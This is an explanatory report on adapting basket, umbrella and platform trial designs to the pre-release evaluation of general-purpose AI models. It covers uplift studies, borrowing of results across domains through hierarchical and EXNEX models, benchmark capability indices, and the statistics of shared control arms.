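# Evaluating general-purpose AI models with methods from basket, umbrella and platform drug trials

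## Why is it hard to test a product that has no single intended use?

Drug regulators judge a medicine by clinical trials, which typically test whether one product helps people with one disease. AI developers also test their products before release, but the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have no comparable single use. People use the same model to draft contracts and write children's stories, and no developer can list in advance everything customers will do with it. Medical researchers have developed trials that cover many drugs or many diseases under one plan, called a master protocol. These trials began in cancer research after separate trials for every treatment became increasingly expensive and difficult, according to *From Estimands to Robust Inference of Treatment Effects in Master Protocol Trials* (2024). A few researchers have suggested that AI testing could adopt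 parts of this method.

### What a stated use fixes

A product's intended use is the purpose, users and setting that its maker states for it, and regulators judge the product against that statement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gives the legal definition for medical devices, which is the general purpose of the product or its function, as the people legally responsible for its labelling objectively intend it. Signs of that intent include their words, the product's design and the way they distribute it.

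Vemurafenib is a cancer drug aimed at tumours with a mutation called BRAF V600, and doctors first used it against melanoma, a skin cancer. Once the stated use is "advanced melanoma with this mutation", it determines most of the trial's design. The population is patients with that diagnosis. The drug has to beat a comparator, which is the treatment those patients would otherwise receive. Researchers measure an endpoint, which is an outcome that matters in that disease, such as how long patients survive. Knowing the use also lets regulators weigh benefit against risk, because side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable when the alternative is death from melanoma.

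If the question is only whether vemurafenib works, without specifying melanoma, it is no longer clear whom to enrol, since the same mutation occurs in tumours of several organs. There is also no single comparator, because each of those cancers has its own standard treatment. Tumour shrinkage might serve as a common endpoint, but the same amount of shrinkage matters more to patients with some cancers than to others. Researchers tried the drug on seven groups of patients with cancers other than melanoma. Burdon, Jaki and colleagues (2024), in *Next generation clinical trials*, report that it showed preliminary activity in some of these cancers but not all. An average over the seven groups would have depended on how many patients of each kind enrolled, and it would have been little help to a doctor treating an individual patient.

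Medical researchers also expect AI tools to have a stated intended use. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out SPIRIT-AI, a 2020 checklist for writing the plans of clinical trials that involve AI. Under its first item, which covers the trial's title, investigators specify the intended use.

### Models without a stated use

A general-purpose AI model has no specified use comparable to the disease named on a drug label. The European Union's AI Act defines it by its breadth of ability instead. Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, an explainer from the German regulator, gives the definition in Article 3(63) of the Act. Such a model "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition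 applies regardless of how the developer markets the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping. The Act's *Recital 97* distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the product someone builds the model into.

Building a general-purpose model into a product only partly restores a single intended use. The FDA describes an app that takes the names of a herb and a drug and reports any interactions recorded in the literature. The agency regards a conventional version as low-risk and generally does not enforce device rules against it. If a generative model runs the same app, it may also recommend a different combination of herb and drug, which is a new function, or report a false interaction. The product's behaviour then goes beyond the maker's stated use, even though that use has not changed, and the FDA has trouble deciding which risk class the device belongs to.

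*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how developers train these models. To build a system for one task, such as screening job applicants, a developer trains it on examples with known answers. An evaluator can hold some of those examples back and count how often the system gets them right. This test has an obvious target, it covers the inputs the system will meet, and a second evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose language model, however, learns to predict missing or following words, which is not what people want it for. Evaluators therefore test broad capabilities such as reasoning, using questions that stand in for real work, but the link between those capabilities and real tasks is, in the paper's words, "often quite tenuous". Companies then adapt the model with further training and prompts,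 which can change its behaviour.

Wang and colleagues therefore argue that evaluating the model alone falls into a "framing trap", a term from earlier work by Selbst, in which the evaluator leaves out the people and institutions around the technology. Concrete harms arise from the combination of a model and an application, so testing the model in isolation cannot adequately reveal them. Their example is California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They object that such an assessment omits how users behave and how organisations use the model.

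The argument is very convincing for harms like discrimination in hiring, which nobody can observe without a hiring process. It is weaker when the danger lies mainly in what a model can do for anyone who asks, such as helping to make a pathogen. Wang and colleagues themselves accept rules aimed at the technology when a risk is severe, plausible and attributable to it, when rules about uses are impractical, and when the benefits outweigh the harms. Even then, particular people with particular skills have to carry out the harm, and an evaluator who wants to measure it must specify who they are.

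### How developers test models now

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods of pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's capabilities and risks before release. In automated benchmarks, a computer gives the model questions with known answers and marks its responses. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal to work towards over many steps. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to behave in dangerous or forbidden ways. Uplift studies are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

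Only the uplift study is a trial in the medical sense. Paskov and colleagues note that multiple-choice benchmarks often leave out the user, and that red-teaming involves people but often lacks the controls needed to estimate cause and effect reliably. However, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) points out that a rigorous uplift study can take many weeks, while a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Some developers have run small uplift studies anyway. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons contributed to the stricter safety level it gave Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

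### The parts of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some of the 153 participants could use LLMs, and the others had only the internet.

The study assigned participants to groups at random. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who do not, so their better results might have nothing to do with the model. Randomisation tends to even out such differences, including the ones nobody thought to measure. The internet-only group was the control arm, and its results are an estimate of what the other participants would have achieved without the model.

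The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Here it was how much access to mid-2025 LLMs, rather than the internet alone, changed the share of novices who completed the core laboratory workflow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, economics and other fields, includes a template for reporting such results. Researchers specify the population and task, the kind of AI access, the change in a human outcome, the comparison and the period. A drug's intended use specifies largely the same details, most of which a benchmark score leaves out.

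The question "How much does AI help with biology?" has no answer until someone chooses an estimand, as three findings about models of the same generation show. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory, 5.2% of the LLM group completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These results do not contradict one another, because the first is about a model answering alone, the second is about people answering questions, and the third is about people handling cells and reagents.

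A type I error means concluding that there is an effect when there is none. Researchers limit its probability in advance to a value called α, commonly 5%. In the laboratory trial the P value was 0.759, meaning that if LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. The risk of a type I error grows with the number of questions tested. If a model has no effect in any of k domains and researchers run an independent test in each, the probability of at least one type I error is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. For eight domains and α = 0.05, that is 34%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends α = 0.005 for novel claims, which would reduce the probability to 4%.

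That advice fits drugs better than it fits dangerous capabilities. A false positive in a drug trial can put a useless medicine on the market. A false positive about an AI model's help with pathogens leads to unneeded precautions, whereas a missed effect may lead to the release of a dangerous model. A stricter α makes misses more likely unless the study has more participants. If the two groups in the laboratory trial were about equal in size, roughly four people completed the workflow with LLMs and five without. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% interval from about nine percentage points worse with LLMs to six points better. An uplift of 15 points, METR's example of a larger effect that future trials might find, is well outside that interval, but a near doubling of the novices' low success rate is within it.

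### Basket, umbrella and platform trials

The FDA's revised draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (June 2026) defines a master protocol as a protocol with multiple substudies that evaluate one or more drugs in one or more diseases within one overall structure. The substudies may have different objectives, and each covers a single drug in a single disease, condition or disease subtype.

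In a basket trial, such as the seven-part vemurafenib trial, researchers evaluate one drug in several diseases or subtypes. In an umbrella trial, they test several drugs at the same time in one disease. Cancer researchers often use "umbrella" more narrowly, for trials that match each patient to a drug by the tumour's mutations, which can be laborious. Burdon and colleagues report that in one such trial, SAFIR-01, 423 patients with metastatic breast cancer agreed to a fresh biopsy, and doctors found a targetable mutation in 195 and started 55 on a matched drug.

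A platform trial continues over time as drugs enter and leave it. *Adaptive platform trials* (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) illustrates the appeal with an intensive-care doctor who has several questions about patients in respiratory failure: which breathing support works best, whether lying face down helps, and how aggressively to feed them. Separate trials would take years, duplicate the same infrastructure and compete for the same patients. The three designs can overlap. The FDA gives the example of a platform trial that evaluates several drugs in several diseases.

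Any master protocol saves effort by sharing sites, staff and data systems. Some designs also share a control arm or use results from related diseases to make the estimate for each disease more precise, which statisticians call borrowing. The FDA says the drawbacks are a longer start-up and the need for a lot of coordination.

The document replaces a December 2023 draft and adds advice on basket trials. The FDA opened it for comment on 24 June 2026. Its header reads "Draft — Not for Implementation", and it does not bind the agency or anyone else. It mainly covers randomised trials meant to support a drug's approval, and its advice may not apply to drugs that no human has yet taken.

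A platform trial is a way to organise experiments. It is unrelated to the FDA's platform technology designation, and a company can have either without the other. The designation is a legal status that lets evidence about a technology in an approved drug support later drugs that use it.

### Which parts correspond

In AI, a basket trial would test one model in several domains, such as legal advice, programming and biology. An umbrella trial would test several models in one domain, and a platform trial would add new models as developers finish them. Some of these analogies fit better than others.

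| In a drug trial | In model testing | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | One version of a model, with its tools and settings | **Doubtful:** the provider may change it during the study |
| Disease | A domain of use or of risk | **Doubtful:** no diagnosis marks where a domain ends |
| Patients | People who attempt a task | Holds if they resemble the users in question |
| Patients | Test tasks, where no people take part | **Doubtful:** evaluators write or select the tasks, with no known population to sample |
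| Placebo or standard treatment | People without the model | **Doubtful:** there is no placebo, and everyday software contains AI |
| Placebo or standard treatment | An earlier model | **Doubtful:** the result is a difference between models, not the effect of having AI |
| Dose | Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do | **Doubtful:** nobody knows what the full dose would be |
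| Endpoint | Success at a task | Partly: the task often stands in for a harm that nobody can ethically produce |
| Substudy | One model in one domain | Holds as a way to divide the work |

The "patients" in an AI evaluation can be tasks or people, and each presents a different sampling problem. Patients in a drug trial come from a population that exists independently of the trial, so researchers can at least ask how closely the sample resembles the rest. A benchmark's questions exist because somebody wrote them, and running a model through them a thousand times measures its performance on those questions very precisely but gives little indication of how it would do on a new one. When the "patients" are people, the users who matter most may be impossible to recruit. A study of biological weapons cannot enrol terrorists, and Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 specialists in uplift studies,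 describe students and professionals taking their place. One specialist who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

Elicitation, or getting useful work out of a model, has no good counterpart in medicine. A patient who swallows a tablet has had the dose, but a participant with access to a model may get little from it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, according to METR, although pictures of an experiment might have helped the model find faults. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices with access to them. Because a trial of this sort measures the model and its user together, it is suited to finding out what beginners can do today but is a poor guide to what they could do after a year's practice.

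An AI model can also change partway through a study, and a similar change to a tablet would spoil a drug trial. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the research team could no longer use the earlier version.

### How far anyone has taken the idea

No developer, government institute or research group appears to have published a master protocol for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The nearest proposal is a short one in METR's commentary on the laboratory trial. METR calls for a series of randomised trials, perhaps two a year, to check the benchmarks that developers run on every release. It adds that testing several models together is more efficient, and in a footnote it imagines a "continuous" trial in which researchers recruit new participants as new models come out. This would in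 effect be a platform trial. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and most of the costs of such work are fixed. METR considers it straightforward to add another model after recruitment, but giving each model its own group would still require more participants.

Medical researchers have gone further, but with AI tools whose intended use is already defined. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that platform trials suit clinical AI because a new version of a model can enter as an additional arm and an old one can be dropped. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* is a master protocol for an adaptive platform trial of health chatbots built on one technology, MARVIN. Each substudy covers a chatbot adapted to one health condition and one group of patients, and none has a control group.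 A tool that predicts a patient's risk has a population and an endpoint before anyone designs the trial, so neither proposal has had to address how to choose them for a general-purpose model.

The specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want shared libraries of tasks and standard control conditions for common settings, both of which a master protocol would need. The study by Zhang and colleagues resembles a master protocol in having several models and eight sets of tasks, but participants in the treatment group could consult any of the models, as a real adversary might, so all the models were in a single arm. The design can measure the gain from access to all the models together, but not how much any one of them contributed, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to release a particular model.

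## Can results from some uses be pooled to judge a model on others?

Suppose a developer tests a model in four domains of use, and it does well in three and badly in the fourth. The poor result may reflect a real weakness, or the developer may have happened to choose tasks that are unusually hard for this model. Statisticians face a similar problem in basket trials when a drug shrinks tumours in several cancers but the trial has too few patients with another cancer to show clearly whether the drug works for them. They can analyse each group separately, pool all the groups, or estimate the effect in each group while borrowing some information from the others.

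### Separate, pooled and borrowed estimates

Say the model completes 80%, 78%, 82% and 40% of the tasks in the four domains, and each score has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is about right for a test of 25 to 40 tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the rate the model would reach over unlimited similar tasks.

Analyzing each domain separately gives a success rate of 40% in the fourth, with a 95% interval from 24% to 56%. The interval is wide because the estimate uses only a quarter of the data. Full pooling treats the four tests as one and gives 70% for every domain, with a standard error of 4 points. This estimate is more precise, but if the differences between domains are real, it is about 10 points too low for the first three and 30 points too high for the fourth.

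Partial borrowing lies between the two. The statistician Viele (2026), in *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, gives the example of a drug for nine diseases that share a biological marker. If the drug works in eight of them, doctors have some reason to expect it to work in the ninth, and if it fails in eight they have reason for pessimism. Statisticians usually express this with a hierarchical model, which has two layers:

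yⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, s²)

θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

yⱼ is the observed score in domain j, θⱼ is the true success rate in that domain, and s is the standard error. In the first line, observed scores scatter around the true rate. In the second, the true rates come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The larger τ is, the more the domains differ, and the less useful the results in three domains are for estimating the rate in the fourth.

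An evaluator then has two pieces of evidence about θⱼ. One is the domain's own score, with variance s², and the other is the average of all the domains, from which θⱼ differs with variance τ². The best estimate weights each piece by the inverse of its variance, which gives the shrinkage formula:

estimate of θⱼ = w × yⱼ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

We hold μ at 70, the average of the four scores, to keep the example simple. If τ is 5 points, w is 25/89, or 0.28, and the estimate for the weak domain is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 70, or about 62%. If τ is 20 points, w is 400/464, or 0.86, and the estimate is about 44%. Setting τ to zero gives full pooling, and letting it grow without limit gives separate analysis.

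| Domain | Observed score | Full pooling | Borrowing, τ = 5 | Borrowing, τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 70% | 73% | 79% |
| Second | 78% | 70% | 72% | 77% |
| Third | 82% | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Fourth | 40% | 70% | 62% | 44% |

If the developer had required a score of 60% before recommending the model for the fourth domain, the model would have passed with τ at 5 and failed with τ at 20, on the same data. The smaller τ also produces false confidence, because its 95% interval for the weak domain, 53% to 70%, excludes the observed score.

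Statisticians usually estimate τ from the results. The four scores have a variance of about 403. The standard error accounts for 64 of this, and the remaining 339 corresponds to a τ of about 18 points. If τ were 5, scores would be this far apart in fewer than one in 200 evaluations. But four domains are very few for estimating a spread, so the estimate depends a lot on the prior, the explicit starting assumption about τ that a Bayesian analyst combines with the data.

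### Exchangeability, and a way out of it

The second layer of the hierarchical model assumes that the substudies' effects are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, evaluators have no reason to expect any one substudy's effect to differ from the others. The true effects may still differ, but someone who knew only the names of the four domains could swap the labels without changing any expectation. The assumption fails if the developer already knows that the fourth domain uses a language that barely appears in the training data.

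According to Viele, the method does the most damage when a drug works well in several diseases and does nothing in several others. The hierarchical model can then place every estimate near the middle, which makes researchers more likely to miss the drug's effect where it works and to conclude that it works where it does not (a type I error). When the true effects are spread out more evenly, the model borrows little and does little harm.

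*Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (Neuenschwander et al., 2016) proposed a variant called EXNEX (exchangeability–nonexchangeability), in which any substudy can be excluded from borrowing. The effect θⱼ comes from the common distribution N(μ, τ²), as before, with probability pⱼ, and from a distribution specific to that substudy, usually much wider, with probability 1 − pⱼ. The analyst sets pⱼ in advance, often at one half, and the data then raise or lower it.

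In the worked example, suppose μ stays at 70 and τ at 5, every pⱼ is 0.5, and each domain has a separate distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 30. The score of 40% is then about 45 times as likely under the separate distribution as under the common one. The probability that the weak domain belongs with the others therefore falls from 50% to about 2%, and its estimate becomes 41% instead of 62%. For the domain that scored 80%, the probability of belonging rises to 75%. A full analysis would also re-estimate μ, which would move towards 80 because the weak domain would have little influence on it.

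EXNEX can identify an outlier only if there is enough data. If the evaluator had run only about six tasks in the weak domain, the standard error would be 20 points, the probability that the domain belongs with the others would fall only to 39%, and the estimate would be 53%. Viele makes the same point about related models that sort diseases into clusters. With small samples, these models may improve little on an ordinary hierarchical model, even though small samples are the reason researchers wanted to borrow data.

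### Vemurafenib and larotrectinib

A cancer drug's effect can depend heavily on the biology of the tumour. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman et al., 2015) reports the seven-group vemurafenib trial, which enrolled 122 patients with the BRAF mutation. Tumours shrank substantially in 8 of 19 patients with lung cancer (42%) and in 6 of 14 with either of two rare disorders of immune cells (43%), but in none of the ten patients with colorectal cancer who took the drug on its own.

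Pooling those three groups gives 14 responses in 43 patients, or 33%. A doctor relying on that average would have expected about three of the ten colorectal patients to respond, and if the true rate were 33%, all ten would fail to respond only about 2% of the time. But the colorectal result alone is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because no responses in ten patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The case for treating colorectal cancer differently became strong only with an explanation from cell biology. When vemurafenib blocks the mutated protein in colorectal cells, a receptor called EGFR switches the growth signal back on. Hyman and colleagues also gave 27 colorectal patients vemurafenib with a second drug that blocks EGFR, and one of the 26 they could assess responded.

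Larotrectinib targets a different fault, in which one of three genes for TRK proteins fuses with another gene and drives the tumour's growth. *Efficacy of Larotrectinib in TRK Fusion–Positive Cancers in Adults and Children* (Drilon and colleagues, 2018) pooled results from 55 patients in three trials. The patients had 17 types of tumour between them, and 75% of the patients responded to the drug (95% confidence interval 61% to 85%). Later that year the FDA approved it for solid tumours with the fusion, wherever in the body they began.

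With about three patients per tumour type, Drilon and colleagues could not have reached useful conclusions about each type separately. Pooling was reasonable because the fusion drives the cancer in each organ and because tumours of many types responded. The tumours in the vemurafenib trial also shared a mutation that the drug acts on, so this is not enough to justify pooling. The tumours also have to depend on the mutation in the same way, and researchers may find out whether they do only by treating patients with each type.

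### When the FDA accepts borrowing

In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FDA allows all three choices. It suggests that separate analyses may suit many basket trials best because they minimise bias, and it asks companies that want to borrow information across diseases to give a scientific justification. The main consideration is how similar the drug's effects are likely to be across the diseases, which depends on whether the diseases work in similar ways, whether the drug acts on them similarly, and whether the trial measures comparable outcomes in each.

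Borrowing is easier to defend when a disease is so rare that researchers could not enrol enough patients for an adequate separate analysis. If the substudy will be the only adequate and well-controlled trial in a disease, the FDA may expect less borrowing and stronger evidence from patients with that disease. Companies can also borrow without a formula, by treating the trial in one disease as the main trial and the results in related diseases as confirmatory evidence.

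The FDA wants companies to choose the method in advance and to work out how often it would give false positives and false negatives, including when the drug works in only one or a few of the diseases. Even if the main test concerns the average effect, companies should estimate the effect in each disease and its uncertainty.

The agency generally does not recommend a stricter α just because a trial covers several diseases. Each disease is a separate clinical question that would otherwise have its own trial, and combining the trials does not change the expected number of type I errors. If a drug has no effect, eight tests at α = 0.05 produce 0.4 false positives on average, whether they are run under one protocol or eight.

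That reasoning applies to an AI developer that decides separately whether to offer a model for legal work, medical work and so on. But a developer deciding whether to release the model at all makes a single decision covering all domains. If a false alarm in any of eight domains would delay the release, the relevant figure is the 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Hierarchical models in AI testing

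Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have built hierarchical models for AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) groups repeated attempts by task, tasks by benchmark, and benchmarks by domain. Its models estimate all these levels at once, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. They use the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps estimated success rates between 0% and 100%.

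In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of them were to reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. That summary is less misleading, but a customer who wants Claude for coding would still do better to use the 47% coding estimate.

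Borrowing barely changed the domain estimates because their standard errors were so small. The standard error for coding was about 1.4 points, so even with τ at 5 points, the shrinkage formula would give the domain's own score a weight of 93%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are becoming more common because a single task for an advanced agent can cost hundreds of dollars. The choice of prior has far more influence in evaluations that small. Their prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the range. A rough calculation suggests that, with 20 questions in each domain, this prior would pull the coding and reasoning estimates almost together and hide a gap of 37 points.

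Repeated attempts do not solve the problem of small samples. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time, so the extra attempts added little information about how it would do on new tasks. An evaluator who counted all 1,650 attempts as independent would underestimate s, and the shrinkage formula would then give too much weight to the domain's own score.

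The same data also cast doubt on using domain labels to decide which results to pool. The coding tasks came from two benchmarks, one of 257 basic Python problems and one of 1,000 data-science problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 37% on the data-science problems, which implies roughly 86% on the basic ones. Its scores therefore differed more between the two coding benchmarks than between coding and reasoning. Borrowing results from one coding benchmark to judge the model on the other would have seemed reasonable, since both involve writing code, but would have given a poor estimate.

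### The common factor in benchmark scores

There is much better evidence that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. (This α has nothing to do with the error rate.) The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

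where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. Several of the researchers work at Epoch AI, a research group that uses the same approach to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

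Ho and colleagues assumed a single capability number for simplicity, and they say that no such number captures everything. Some results differ systematically from their predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They see this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, notes Epoch AI's warning that a specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

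Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested the assumption more directly, using the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) on twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three underlying factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Zhu then hid each of four benchmarks of professional and agent work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. That advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so for most purposes a single index does nearly as well as three factors.

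Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. The first factor closely follows release date, and its share fell to 59.6% when Zhu removed the trend over time, although the size of the drop is very uncertain. A single index is therefore good at telling a 2026 model from a 2024 one. But before a release, a developer usually wants to compare the new model with others from the same few months, and 77% probably overstates how well the index would do that.

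A common factor means that stronger models tend to do better across benchmarks, but one model can still score 80% on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one. The worked example shrank a score towards the model's own average. Evaluators should instead shrink it towards what models of similar overall strength achieve on the same benchmark. If earlier models of that strength averaged 45% in the fourth domain, borrowing with τ at 5 gives 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 45, or about 44%. The model is then slightly below average for its strength in a difficult domain, which is consistent with its 80% elsewhere.

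Medical researchers rarely have such a record, because few diseases have had hundreds of similar drugs tested against them, but AI evaluators have one for popular benchmarks. Zhu's predictions also depended on such a record, because other models' scores on the hidden benchmark showed how it relates to the rest. The method cannot be used for a domain where nobody has tested any model.

### Uneven results within one company

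Results from ordinary work can vary much more than the common factor might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's own AI research. The agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both are technical jobs in one company, yet the gap between their success rates is wider than the gap between the strong and weak domains in the worked example.

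Between March and October 2026, however, success rates rose by almost the same amount on shorter and longer tasks. They rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, so the gap stayed at about ten points. This is what one would expect if a general capability raises performance on many tasks at once and each kind of task keeps its own difficulty. If so, improvement on one kind of task is some evidence of improvement on another, but a high success rate on one is poor evidence of a high rate on the other.

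These figures are less controlled than benchmark scores because they come from work that OpenAI's researchers handed to agents. People may well delegate the jobs they expect an agent to handle, so the true gap between kinds of work could be larger or smaller.

### What would take the place of the mutation?

Borrowing results from some tasks to judge a model on others has to be justified by a property the tasks share. In a basket trial, borrowing is justified by something that the diseases have in common and that the drug acts on. Giving every patient the same drug isn't enough, since all basket trials do that. Hyman and colleagues, for example, gave identical tablets to people with lung cancer and colorectal cancer. The model corresponds to the drug, so using the same model, with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), for every task isn't enough either.

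The most natural basis for pooling is a shared skill. Finding a clause in a long contract and finding a drug interaction in a long medical record may both depend on retrieving one fact from a large text. If a model fails at both for the same reason, a test of one is evidence about the other. But evaluators have to guess which skills a task requires by reading it, whereas a laboratory can detect a TRK fusion before treatment begins. The two coding benchmarks suggest that such guesses can be badly wrong.

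The pattern of scores across earlier models is easier to measure. If two benchmarks have ranked models in nearly the same order for years, an evaluator can borrow information between them without knowing why they agree. But this is only a correlation, and a developer may break it by training heavily for one of the two tasks. Similarly, vemurafenib worked well in melanoma but poorly in colorectal cancer.

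The FDA's condition that outcomes be comparable would also rule out much casual pooling, because 80% on multiple-choice questions and 80% on day-long programming projects are different achievements. The advice to borrow less when a substudy is the only good trial is especially important for tests of dangerous capabilities, where shrinkage can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at 20%, 22% and 18% of tasks in three hazardous domains and 60% in a fourth. With τ at 5 and μ at 30, the average of the four rates, the estimate for the fourth domain falls to 38%. A cautious evaluator would report the 60% beside any estimate that borrows from other domains, and would not let borrowing bring a worrying score below a safety threshold.

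Borrowing would save the most money in uplift studies, which are expensive to repeat for every kind of work. But no one has run such studies on dozens of models, so there are no data for estimating τ or learning which domains have correlated results. Automated benchmarks have been run on that many models, but most are cheap enough that a developer can run the missing test instead of borrowing.

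## What does a shared control arm save, and what would it be for AI?

An uplift study needs a control group that works without the AI model, usually about half of the participants. A developer who ran a separate study for each of four models would recruit four such groups to do the same thing. In umbrella and platform trials, researchers often recruit one control group instead and compare every drug against it. This shared control arm greatly reduces the number of participants needed. But if the control group is misleading, every comparison is wrong in the same direction.

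### The square-root rule

Suppose researchers compare K drugs with one control group. Each drug arm has n people, the control arm has m, and outcomes vary from person to person with variance σ² in every arm. The difference between the average outcome on a drug and the average among the controls then has variance

V = σ²(1/n + 1/m)

A smaller V means a more precise result. The total number of people, N = Kn + m, is fixed, so a larger control arm means smaller drug arms. If a fraction p of the participants are controls, then m = pN and n = (1 − p)N/K, which gives

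V = (σ²/N) × (K/(1 − p) + 1/p)

V is smallest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which happens when K/(1 − p)² = 1/p². Taking square roots gives (1 − p)/p = √K, so p = 1/(1 + √K) and m = n√K. The control arm should be larger than each drug arm because each control participant contributes to all K comparisons, while each drug participant contributes to only one.

The FDA works through an example with four drugs and 600 people. Since √4 is 2, the best split is 200 controls and 100 people on each drug, and V is σ²(1/100 + 1/200), or 0.015σ². Four separate two-arm trials would need about 133 people in each of eight groups to match that, or 1,067 in all. Most of the saving comes from sharing the controls, because five equal arms would reach the same precision with 667 people. The square-root rule saves the remaining 67.

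More generally, a shared design for K drugs needs (1 + √K)²/(4K) times as many people as separate trials. That is 73% as many for two drugs, 56% for four and 44% for nine, and always more than 25%. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used 153 people to compare a group with AI access to one without. Testing four models separately at the same precision would take 612 people, while a design with a shared control arm would take about 344.

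The rule assumes that all the arms start together. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rule is generally not the best choice when the arms start at different times. The paper considers two drugs and a fixed total number of patients, and compares each drug only with controls who enrolled at the same time as its patients. If the second drug enters after more than half of the patients have enrolled, the best plan amounts to two separate trials in sequence. A developer that finishes models many months apart would therefore save little by sharing a control group.

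The rule also doesn't account for comparisons between the drugs. With 100 people on each drug, the estimated difference between two drugs has a variance of 0.02σ², compared with 0.0167σ² if all five arms had 120. An AI developer deciding which of two models to release might therefore prefer arms of equal size.

### Errors that come together

If the controls happen to do unusually badly, every drug looks better than it is. The covariance between two comparisons is the variance of the control average, σ²/m, and dividing it by V gives their correlation:

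ρ = (1/m) / (1/n + 1/m) = n/(n + m)

ρ is 1/3 when the control arm is twice the size of each drug arm, and 1/2 when all arms are equal. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives the same formula for a heart trial in which patients received a drug, an implanted defibrillator or a placebo pill.

Suppose four drugs are all useless, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. (The usual 5% covers errors in both directions.) Numerical integration gives these probabilities:

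| Control arms | Correlation | At least one type I error | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each drug | 0 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| One, twice the size of a drug arm | 1/3 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
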